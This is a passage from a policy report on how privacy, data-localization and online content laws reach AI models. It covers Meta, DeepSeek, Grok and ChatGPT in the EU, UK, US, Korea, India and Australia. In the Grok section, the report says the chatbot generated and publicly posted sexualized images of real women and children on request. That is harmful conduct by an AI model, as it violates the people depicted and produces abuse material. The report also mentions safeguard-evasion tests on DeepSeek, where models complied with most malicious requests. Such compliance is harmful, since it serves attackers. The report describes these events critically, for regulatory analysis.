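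Such talks led Meta to delay and change its AI training plans. In June 2024, the company was about to train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Meta paused at the DPC's request. It began training on May 27, 2025, after the EDPB's opinion, with a simpler objection form and a longer notice period.

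A German consumer association sought an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on May 23, 2025. The judges accepted that building AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective way to do it with less data. In weighing that interest against users' rights, they counted in Meta's favor that the posts were already public, that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names, and that users could object or make their posts private.

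The court's reasoning was weaker on sensitive data. A user can object to training on her own posts, but her neighbor may have written about her illness. The judges held that, for people described in someone else's post, Article 9's ban takes effect only once they ask for removal. That makes training workable, but it puts the burden on people who may not know the post exists. The ruling came in summary proceedings, so a full trial could still end differently.

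Brazil took a tougher line at first, under its own data protection law. On July 2, 2024, its regulator, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train generative AI or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The ANPD objected to Meta's legal basis, its poor notice to users and its use of children's data. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the order on August 30, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and exclude accounts of people under 18 from training.

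### American orders to delete models

US regulators have gone further in one respect by making companies destroy models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this under its consumer protection powers, on the theory that a company should not keep what it built with unlawfully obtained data.

In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to delete the algorithms it derived from them. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum, which had misled users about its face recognition feature, agreed to delete the models it had trained on their pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In a 2023 settlement with the FTC, Amazon's camera company, Ring, agreed to delete models derived from customers'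 private videos.

None of these orders applied to a frontier model. The companies had mostly built narrow tools from identifiable collections of data, and could replace them fairly cheaply. All of them settled except Cambridge Analytica, which had gone bankrupt, so judges have had little chance to rule on how far the remedy extends.

The US has no general federal law that requires a legal basis for using personal data, so the FTC would have difficulty showing that scraping public web pages was unlawful. It would have an easier case against a developer that broke a promise to customers not to train on their files. Even then, the FTC would have to persuade a court that deleting an entire general-purpose model was a fair response to the misuse of part of its training data.

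### Removing one person from a model

A model has no separate record of a person that a company could delete as quickly as a customer's row in a database. During training, each batch of text slightly changes a huge number of weights, and later batches change the same weights again. The traces of one person's phone number are therefore spread across the model and mixed with everything else it learned.

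The only sure way to remove that person's data from a model is to retrain the model without it, which is enormously expensive for a frontier model. Researchers have proposed dividing the data among several smaller models so that a deletion requires retraining only one. But a language model gets much of its ability from learning on all its data together, so dividing the data would probably reduce performance too much.

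Developers can instead train a model further so that it stops giving certain answers, a technique called unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested methods designed to do this without harming the model's other abilities. On average, the models still retained 21 percent of the material they were meant to forget. Compressing the models by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to save memory, raised the share to 83 percent, which indicates that unlearning had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

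Filtering a chatbot's answers is cheaper than changing the model's weights. In 2024, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth. The company said it could block information about him but not correct the date, according to the complaint that noyb filed for him. Filters can also block the wrong names. Later that year, ChatGPT refused to write the name David Mayer, which OpenAI blamed on a tool that had flagged it by mistake.

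These methods may satisfy someone who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating a falsehood, but they fit poorly with a right to erasure, which concerns the data a company holds as well as the data it shows.

### How much the orders changed

Some orders did change what companies trained on. X lost 12 weeks of posts, Meta went without European posts for almost a year, and the ANPD kept Brazilian minors' accounts out of Meta's data. These changes matter to the people concerned, but the data involved is small compared with the amount of text that goes into a frontier model, and there is no sign that the orders made any model less capable.

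Most of the other changes affected notices, objection forms, age checks and regional access. An urgent order in Italy made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks, and Italy used the same kind of order against DeepSeek in 2025. Meta withheld some versions of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. No authority is publicly known to have made a developer delete or retrain a frontier model.

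The EDPB's criteria make an order to delete a model unlikely. A regulator has to consider whether a measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could fix the problem in another way. The more a model cost to train, the stronger the developer's argument that deletion is disproportionate, although a large model usually draws on more people's data.

A temporary ban is more credible because it can be reversed, and the Italian case shows that such a ban can take a leading chatbot offline within days. But the regulator needs a data protection reason to impose one, so dangerous capabilities alone would not be enough.

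### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The European Commission proposed this provision, Article 88c, in November 2025, in a set of data amendments presented alongside the Digital Omnibus on AI. The data amendments are still under negotiation.

EU member states have changed their position on whether AI systems may rely on "legitimate interest" to use personal data. In April their draft rejected the article that would allow this, which Agence Europe reported as a final decision in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later, a compromise text restored legitimate interest, according to Tar and Newman (2026) in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. The governments agreed on their position on October 21, with the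 article renumbered 88bis.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use, and people would keep the right to object. Sensitive data could be in the training set only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If that were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Filtering would then be a lawful substitute for erasing sensitive data from the model's weights. It is less clear how a developer that published the weights could keep the data from third parties.

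The member states also kept the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. They would instead add a rule that pseudonymized data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names, does not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. This could make it easier to buy datasets for training. Companies would have to report a data breach to regulators only if it was likely to pose a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

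Businesses mainly want certainty. They already rely on legitimate interest, but a regulator can challenge their reasoning years after training, when the data is already in the model's weights. Some think the member states have conceded too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the draft in June for moving much of the reform into explanatory passages and EDPB guidance, which lack the force of binding articles. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, also calls the retreat from simplification a step in the wrong direction.

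The privacy campaign group Noyb calls the draft "digital expropriation" and says it would generally let AI companies' profits override people's rights. It argues that the article's references to safeguards add nothing because those duties already apply, and that the largest American companies would gain most because they hold the most data. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Schrems warns that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game".

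If Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives, noyb overstates the legal change, since the Cologne court had already allowed Meta's training under the existing law. But noyb is right about the safeguards. A Facebook user who gets a notice can object to training, but a clause that mainly confirms this right does little for someone who may never learn that a developer copied an old forum post containing their name. Lawmakers could help more by requiring some of the safeguards the EDPB suggested, such as a waiting period before training and respect for websites that refuse scraping.

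Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although Germany's reported objections concerned matters such as cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political camps were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament can start negotiating with the governments only after that, so for now developers still have to justify their training under the existing GDPR.

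## Data localization and limits on sending data abroad

A developer with a legal basis for using personal data may still not be allowed to send it abroad. Some countries require companies to keep certain data, or a copy of it, in the country, a requirement known as data localization. Others let data leave only under certain conditions, or ban transfers to particular countries. Chatbots easily trigger these rules because each prompt goes to wherever the model runs, where the company often keeps a log of the conversation.

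### Four kinds of rule

The strictest rules require companies to store data only inside the country. India's central bank has required this for payment data since 2018. Companies can process a payment abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy within a day. Other rules require companies only to keep a copy in the country. Indian companies, for example, must back up their accounts every day on a server in India but can keep the originals elsewhere.

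The GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU if the European Commission has found the destination's privacy protection adequate or if the company provides safeguards such as standard contract terms. The United States instead bans certain deals that would give six named countries access to Americans' data.

| Rule | Training on local data | Running the model abroad | User logs |
|---|---|---|---|
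| Storage only at home | Usually has to happen in the country | Possible only if the rule allows temporary processing abroad | Stay in the country |
| Copy at home | Can happen abroad | Allowed | Can go abroad if a copy stays |
| Conditional transfer | Can happen abroad if the company meets the conditions | Allowed on the same conditions | Can go abroad with safeguards |
| Ban on named countries | Can happen anywhere else | Allowed from anywhere else | Must stay out of reach of the named countries |

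Rules that require data to be stored in the country rarely mention model weights. A developer could therefore train a model there and send the weights abroad, unless a regulator decided that the weights still contained some of the personal data used in training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers it possible for weights to contain such data.

### DeepSeek's app in Italy, South Korea and Germany

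After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, millions of people downloaded its app, which sent their prompts to servers in China. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the app what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) calls their reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announces an urgent order, dated January 30, against processing Italian users' data.

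DeepSeek had already removed its app from Italian app stores, but its website still worked, as did the service for registered users. The order was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj's *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026).

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) achieved more by negotiating. DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected Korean law when it launched, and on February 15, 2025, it withdrew the app from Korean stores at the regulator's request. The withdrawal stopped only new downloads, and The Korea Times (2025) reported that the web version and installed apps kept working.

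Investigators found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to at least three companies in China and one in the United States without clear consent, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. One of them, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company linked to ByteDance, had received the full text of prompts. DeepSeek said the transfers helped with security and app design. The PIPC saw no need to send whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10.

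The app returned to Korean stores on April 28. By then DeepSeek had added an age check and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. The PIPC also recommended that it:

- delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano
- establish a legal basis for sending data overseas and explain the transfers in Korean
- appoint a representative in South Korea
- erase any data it had collected from children under 14
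- improve its security

If DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within 10 days, they would have the force of an official correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Christakis and Raj say that DeepSeek accepted them and that the PIPC planned inspections at least twice a year. But Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as only partial.

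Korean users got better information, a choice about training and an end to one data transfer, but the PIPC did not require DeepSeek to store their data in South Korea. According to its December 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek still collected, processed and stored users' data in China.

On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, so on June 27 she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The companies had to review the notice, and both decided to keep the app.

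Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarizes an argument by Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, that Berlin should have issued a formal order under Article 9 of the DSA instead of a notice. The notice did not bind Apple or Google, and it left them to judge a complicated privacy dispute. An order would have been binding, and the companies could have appealed it.

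Christakis also thinks Berlin relied on the wrong part of the GDPR. Under EDPB guidelines, a "transfer" happens when one organization passes data to another. Someone in Berlin who types into DeepSeek's app gives the data directly to DeepSeek, so the conditions for transfers don't apply, although the GDPR's other duties do. Oddly, this means a German company that hires a Chinese cloud provider must meet conditions that a Chinese company serving Germans directly can skip.

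The Berlin commissioner referred to transfers to Chinese "data processors". If DeepSeek passed German users' prompts to a separate company, as it did with South Korean users' prompts, that step could count as a transfer. Italy's regulator avoided the question of whether a transfer had occurred by relying on the general duty to keep data secure.

European regulators had more success with a narrower demand. On May 21, 2025, Greece's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of foreign companies that serve Europeans. DeepSeek appointed one a week later.

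### Why the weights stayed available

DeepSeek had also published R1's weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell them. The Italian order covered only what two companies did with Italian users' data. A hospital in Milan that ran the weights on its own computers would send nothing to either company, so the order would not affect it. The hospital would still have GDPR duties toward its patients.

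While the app was suspended, the head of the PIPC called companies' use of open models "something to be encouraged", according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*. He added that agencies should watch for security problems.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960 percent in the nine months after R1's release, according to a US government evaluation that Christakis and Raj cite. The models spread quickly while regulators were concentrating on the app. The app restrictions did not cover the weights, so the increase does not prove that the restrictions failed. Christakis and Raj credit regulation with keeping DeepSeek's market share low in the West, but ChatGPT's head start may also explain much of that.

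Running DeepSeek's weights locally keeps prompts out of China but does not make the model safer. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's models locally and tried 17 well-known ways around their safeguards. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the models complied with 94 to 100 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for American models.

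The US government has used procurement law to restrict products built on DeepSeek's model. An order published in October 2026 requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That wording could cover software that runs DeepSeek's weights entirely inside the United States.

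### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

Since April 8, 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that would give foreign adversaries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The rule as issued names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", including companies that are based in those countries or have at least half their ownership there, and foreigners who live there or work for such companies.

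The thresholds depend on how sensitive the data is. UCSF's *Department of Justice (DOJ) Executive Order 14117* and Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, both guides to the rule, list them.

| Type of data | Amount that counts as "bulk" |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | More than 1,000 people |
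| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 people for each |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 people |

A company can't avoid a threshold by splitting a sale into small batches, because under the definition in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, deals with the same foreign party over 12 months count together. Encrypting the data or removing names doesn't avoid the threshold either.

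The rule prohibits most "data brokerage" with covered persons. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, this includes selling data, leasing access to it or otherwise providing it in a commercial deal. For example, an American AI company with chat logs in which 50,000 users describe their illnesses could not license them to a laboratory in Shenzhen. It could license them to a French laboratory only if that laboratory agreed in the contract not to pass them on commercially to a country of concern or a covered person.

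Employing staff abroad is a "restricted" transaction rather than a prohibited one. If the company hired engineers in Beijing who could open the logs, it would have to meet federal security requirements meant to keep them from seeing the data in usable form. It would also need a compliance program and annual audits, which have been required since October 2025.

The Justice Department also applies the rule to models that can reveal their training data. In an example reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data, and the chatbot can repeat some of it. The rule prohibits the subsidiary from selling its parent company a subscription if the subsidiary knew or should have known that users could extract the data.

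The rule has two large gaps for AI. It excludes most information that is lawfully and freely available to the public, so it has little effect on training with ordinary web pages. Its definition of brokerage also excludes recipients who collect data directly from the people it describes. The ban therefore doesn't appear to cover an American typing her medical history into DeepSeek's app, for much the same reason that a German user's prompts may not count as a transfer under the GDPR.

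### China, Vietnam and India

In China, operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids, must store personal information and important data within the country. Other companies need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before they send abroad any important data, personal information on more than 1 million people in a year, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. The CAC set these thresholds in March 2024, when it relaxed its rules. Smaller transfers usually require a standard contract or a certificate, but companies sending non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people need neither.

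Limits on sending data abroad have affected how Tesla trains its driving software. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company send its training video abroad and that the US government would not let it train in China. Tesla instead used videos of Chinese streets from the internet.

Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must file an impact assessment within 60 days of first transferring personal data abroad, and fines for breaking the transfer rules can reach 5 percent of the previous year's revenue. The law counts processing data from Vietnam on a foreign platform as a transfer, so it applies more readily to foreign chatbots than the GDPR does. But it exempts people who send their own data abroad, and a chatbot company could argue that its users are doing this.

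India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows personal data to be sent abroad by default, but the government can name countries to which transfers are restricted. Under rules issued in November 2025, officials can also require the largest data handlers to keep specified personal data in India. The rules give companies 18 months before most duties begin, so this power has not yet been tested on a large AI provider.

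### In-country processing and its costs

AI companies have responded by letting business customers choose where their data is stored. By November 2025, OpenAI offered storage in Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. For ChatGPT, this mostly covered saved conversations, and the model could still run elsewhere.

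Microsoft went further that month, promising to process prompts to its Copilot assistant inside Australia, India, Japan and the United Kingdom by the end of the year, and inside 11 more countries, including Canada and Germany, in 2026.

Foreign governments can still reach data stored on local servers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that an American company controls, wherever the data is stored. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement.

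Most estimates of the cost of localization predate ChatGPT. Leviathan Security, a consulting firm, calculated in 2015 that companies in some countries would pay 30 to 60 percent more for computing if they had to use local data centers. AI could make the difference larger, because a provider needs expensive chips in each country and can't use them to serve foreign users while local customers sleep. Delays from distance matter less, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and return, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer.

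Some companies instead leave the market or are blocked from it. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not storing Russians' data in Russia, and DeepSeek left Italy's app stores rather than argue its case.

### Control over data and control over models

Supporters of localization hope local servers will give the state control over the model as well as the data. Officials can inspect a data center in their own country, question its staff or shut it down, whereas the Garante could only send letters to China. But a company can store logs in one country and run the model in another. Even if the model runs locally, the state can stop the local service but has little control over how the developer trains the next version.

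South Korea provides the best evidence that regulators can use transfer rules against a model. The privacy regulator, the PIPC, found that the payment company Kakao Pay had illegally sent customers' data to China, and cited this breach as grounds for ordering the deletion of a model, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. The model scored customers and was far smaller than a frontier model. Christakis and Raj think South Korea's record of tough enforcement helps explain why DeepSeek cooperated there but resisted in Europe.

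The order still depended on the misuse of personal data, not on what the model could do. Localization does little to protect a country from losing access to a model that a foreign company controls. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access wherever they stored their data, while anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek's weights could keep using them.

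## Online safety and content laws applied to AI outputs

Content laws give regulators power over what a model produces, wherever the company keeps its servers. Most of these laws assume that one person creates content, a service carries it and other people see it. A chatbot service also generates the content, so officials must decide whether an answer is user content, a search result or the company's own speech. Each classification brings different duties.

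### Who is the author of a chatbot's answer?

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces it, the act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. When someone posts a picture generated by a chatbot on a social network, the picture becomes user content. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* notes that the network then has the same duties as for a picture made by a person.

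The search category is less settled. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a House of Lords speaker complained that some companies call generative AI a search service, which the act fully covers, while others argue the opposite.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) shields companies from liability for illegal material users ask them to store, as long as the companies don't know about it and remove it promptly once they do. This protection fits a chatbot's answers badly, because the user supplies only the question. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an injunction against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over a false statement its chatbot Grok had posted about a campaign group's funding, treating the statement as the company's own.

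In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over information that somebody else provided. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as its provider, so an AI developer will struggle to argue that somebody else provided its model's answers. That argument is stronger when the model only quotes a web page. Even without Section 230 protection, the plaintiff still has to prove defamation, negligence or some other wrong.

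| Output | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act | US Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture posted on a social network | User content, which the network must police | Hosted content, with extra duties for the largest networks | Network usually immune, but less clearly if its own chatbot made the picture |
| Answer drawn from a web search | Search content | Search engine duties, strictest above 45 million EU users | Immunity likely for quotations, doubtful for summaries |
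| Private answer without a search | Not covered unless pornographic | Unsettled | Immunity doubtful |

### The Grok images

Grok has its own app and website, as well as an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. In late December 2025, X users began asking the account to alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed, in bikinis or in sexual positions. Grok posted the results publicly. Requests surged on December 31 after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

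An analysis for The New York Times found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The analysis used one AI model to detect women in a sample of 525,000 images and another to classify whether the images were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women.

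The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk once sued, classified about 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period as sexualized, which implies about three million sexualized images in total. Its estimate is different partly because it included men and children. It also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so neither estimate is a count of illegal images.

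The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the center's criteria include images that may not meet the legal definition, such as a picture of a child in swimwear. Even if only a small share met that definition, Grok would have published hundreds or thousands of such images in 11 days.

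X limited the account's image tool to paying users on January 8. On January 14 it announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. A day later, 29 of the 101 images of children in the center's sample were still accessible.

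Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X had not extended the restrictions to Grok's app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, put Grok-related legal risks at more than 460 million euros in its filing for a stock market listing.

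### The British and European investigations

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue, which include assessing the risk of illegal content, taking proportionate steps to keep it away from users, and removing it swiftly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to require payment companies to withdraw from a service or internet providers to block it.

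Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. In February and March, Ofcom researchers also tested Grok on X from accounts the regulator controlled, according to plans summarized by Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

On February 3, however, Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the act does not cover most private chatbot output. Ofcom's rules could therefore apply to an image in a reply on X, while most of them would not apply to the same image in Grok's app. The UK's privacy regulator could investigate Grok itself, and that day it opened an investigation into whether X and xAI had used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok and had built in adequate safeguards.

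Ofcom found that unverified accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed the fault, and in October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, dropping the child protection duties without making findings on them. By early December it had not announced even a provisional finding on the Grok images.

The European Commission opened its case on January 26. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies the legal basis as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services. Platforms must also send the Commission a special risk report before they introduce functions with a critical impact on their risks, and officials are examining whether X did so for Grok, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender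 systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). This duty comes close to a pre-release check on an AI product, although the platform writes the report itself and does not need approval to go ahead.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the DSA also requires platforms to assess. Her argument is strong for the Grok account, which published the images on X, but more debatable for the separate app.

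The Commission had not decided the case as of December 3. It had fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, but for other breaches of the DSA, including deceptive blue checkmarks. X has challenged that fine in the EU's General Court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department asked in September to support the challenge. The Commission can expect similar opposition if it penalizes X over Grok.

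So far, public pressure and the threat of penalties have changed Grok more than any regulator's decision has. X restricted the public account within about two weeks of the surge. It left the app alone, which may have been because of the limits of Ofcom's powers or because the bad publicity was about the public account.

### Britain closes part of the gap

In February the UK government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers" to follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, according to DW. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an act he already considers too prescriptive.

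The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on April 29. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to any internet service that can produce AI content, to reduce harm from illegal output or from the use of AI in serious crimes. The firm notes that this does not cover output that is dangerous but legal. Ministers had not used the power by early December.

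Other parts of the 2026 act apply more directly. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) says that platforms and search services must deal with reported intimate images within 48 hours. The act also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply tools for generating child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images of real people. These offenses can cover a model fine-tuned for either purpose, even before it produces an image.

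### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI had declared that the service exceeded the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The legal argument depends on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, because the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of the search function alone.

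By January 2027, OpenAI must start meeting the DSA's strictest requirements:

- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, public security, minors and users' mental health
- undergo independent audits
- give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks
- publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows

Many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, to draft a letter or talk about their problems, for example. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. The meaning of that phrase is disputed in the Grok case, and a broad reading there would make it harder for OpenAI to limit its risk assessment to search.

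Even on a narrow reading, OpenAI would have to examine how the underlying model selects and presents what it finds. The two lawyers argue that this examination can extend from training data to the ranking of answers. The DSA would then influence model design without setting a technical standard for it. An assessment of public security risks could also cover cyberattacks or weapons, which content regulators have rarely examined in chatbots. How much the DSA adds to the AI Act's duties depends on whether the Commission challenges weak assessments, and X's reports are not an encouraging example.

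### India's advisory and its three-hour rule

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act of 2000 gives legal immunity to intermediaries, companies that carry or store material for others, if they follow the government's due diligence rules. In February 2024 a minister accused Google of breaking those rules after its chatbot Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

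On March 1, 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Startups and investors protested, and the minister replied that the requirement was meant for large platforms. Two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept a request to label unreliable output. The Information Technology Act doesn't mention licenses for AI models, so the ministry would have had trouble defending the first version in court.

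India's IT ministry made binding rules for synthetic media in February 2026 by amending its 2021 regulations for online intermediaries. The rules took effect on February 20 and cover realistic audio, images and video created or altered by computer. Services that make such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed lasting identifying data. They must also use technical measures to stop users from making illegal material, including child sexual abuse images and intimate images of people who have not consented. Large social networks must ask users whether their posts are synthetic and check the answers. The rules do not cover ordinary chatbot text.

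Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove content after a court or government order, and two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints about nudity, sexual images and some kinds of impersonation. These limits apply to human work as well as AI output. Three hours leaves little time to question a doubtful order, so a cautious company will usually remove the post.

Indian courts have taken different views of government powers over online content. In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court held that platforms need to remove content only after a court order or government notice, not whenever a private person complains. In 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down a government fact-checking unit. But in September 2025, the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to an official portal for takedown orders, and X appealed. The first two rulings could support a challenge to the new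 deadlines, though neither concerned a time limit.

The threat of lost immunity worked on X during the Grok episode. On January 2, 2026, the ministry gave the company 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene images. X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to Indian press reports citing officials. The threat would be weaker against a company that offers only a private chatbot. If the chatbot's answers are the company's own speech, the company may never have had an intermediary's immunity.

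### Australia's standard for models

Australia has gone further than the others in applying content law to models themselves. Its Online Safety Act 2021 lets the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, write binding standards when an industry's own code falls short. A standard for websites, apps and other "designated internet services" took effect on December 22, 2024. It covers the most serious classes of illegal material, including child sexual exploitation and content that promotes terrorism.

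The standard applies to two kinds of AI business. One provides "high impact" generative AI services, which people could use to make sexually explicit or extremely violent material. A general chatbot can avoid this category if its safeguards make that risk immaterial, which gives developers a reason to build strong safeguards before launch. Services in the category must regularly test their models for misuse, then adjust the models or add other protections.

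The other kind is a platform that distributes models for download, such as Hugging Face. It cannot monitor what people do with weights on their own computers, so it must set terms of use that ban making the prohibited material, act when it learns of a breach, and handle complaints. The platform's terms therefore apply the standard indirectly to developers who upload models. Companies that break the standard risk civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

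Most known successes of Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, have come from warnings. In September 2025, it formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services had been used on pictures of Australian schoolchildren. That November, the company withdrew Australian access to three sites that had been attracting about 100,000 visits a month from the country. Hugging Face changed its terms the same month, after eSafety raised concerns that Australians were using downloaded models to make child abuse images. Uploaders must now take steps to reduce that risk, and Hugging Face must enforce the new terms or face action itself.

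These measures reduce supply where it is easiest to find. They do little about copies already on people's computers or distributors that ignore Australian law. The standard also barely addresses frontier models' most dangerous technical abilities, so a service could pass every test for abusive images with a model that is excellent at breaking into computer networks.

### The American 48-hour duty

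The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek civil penalties from platforms that don't comply.

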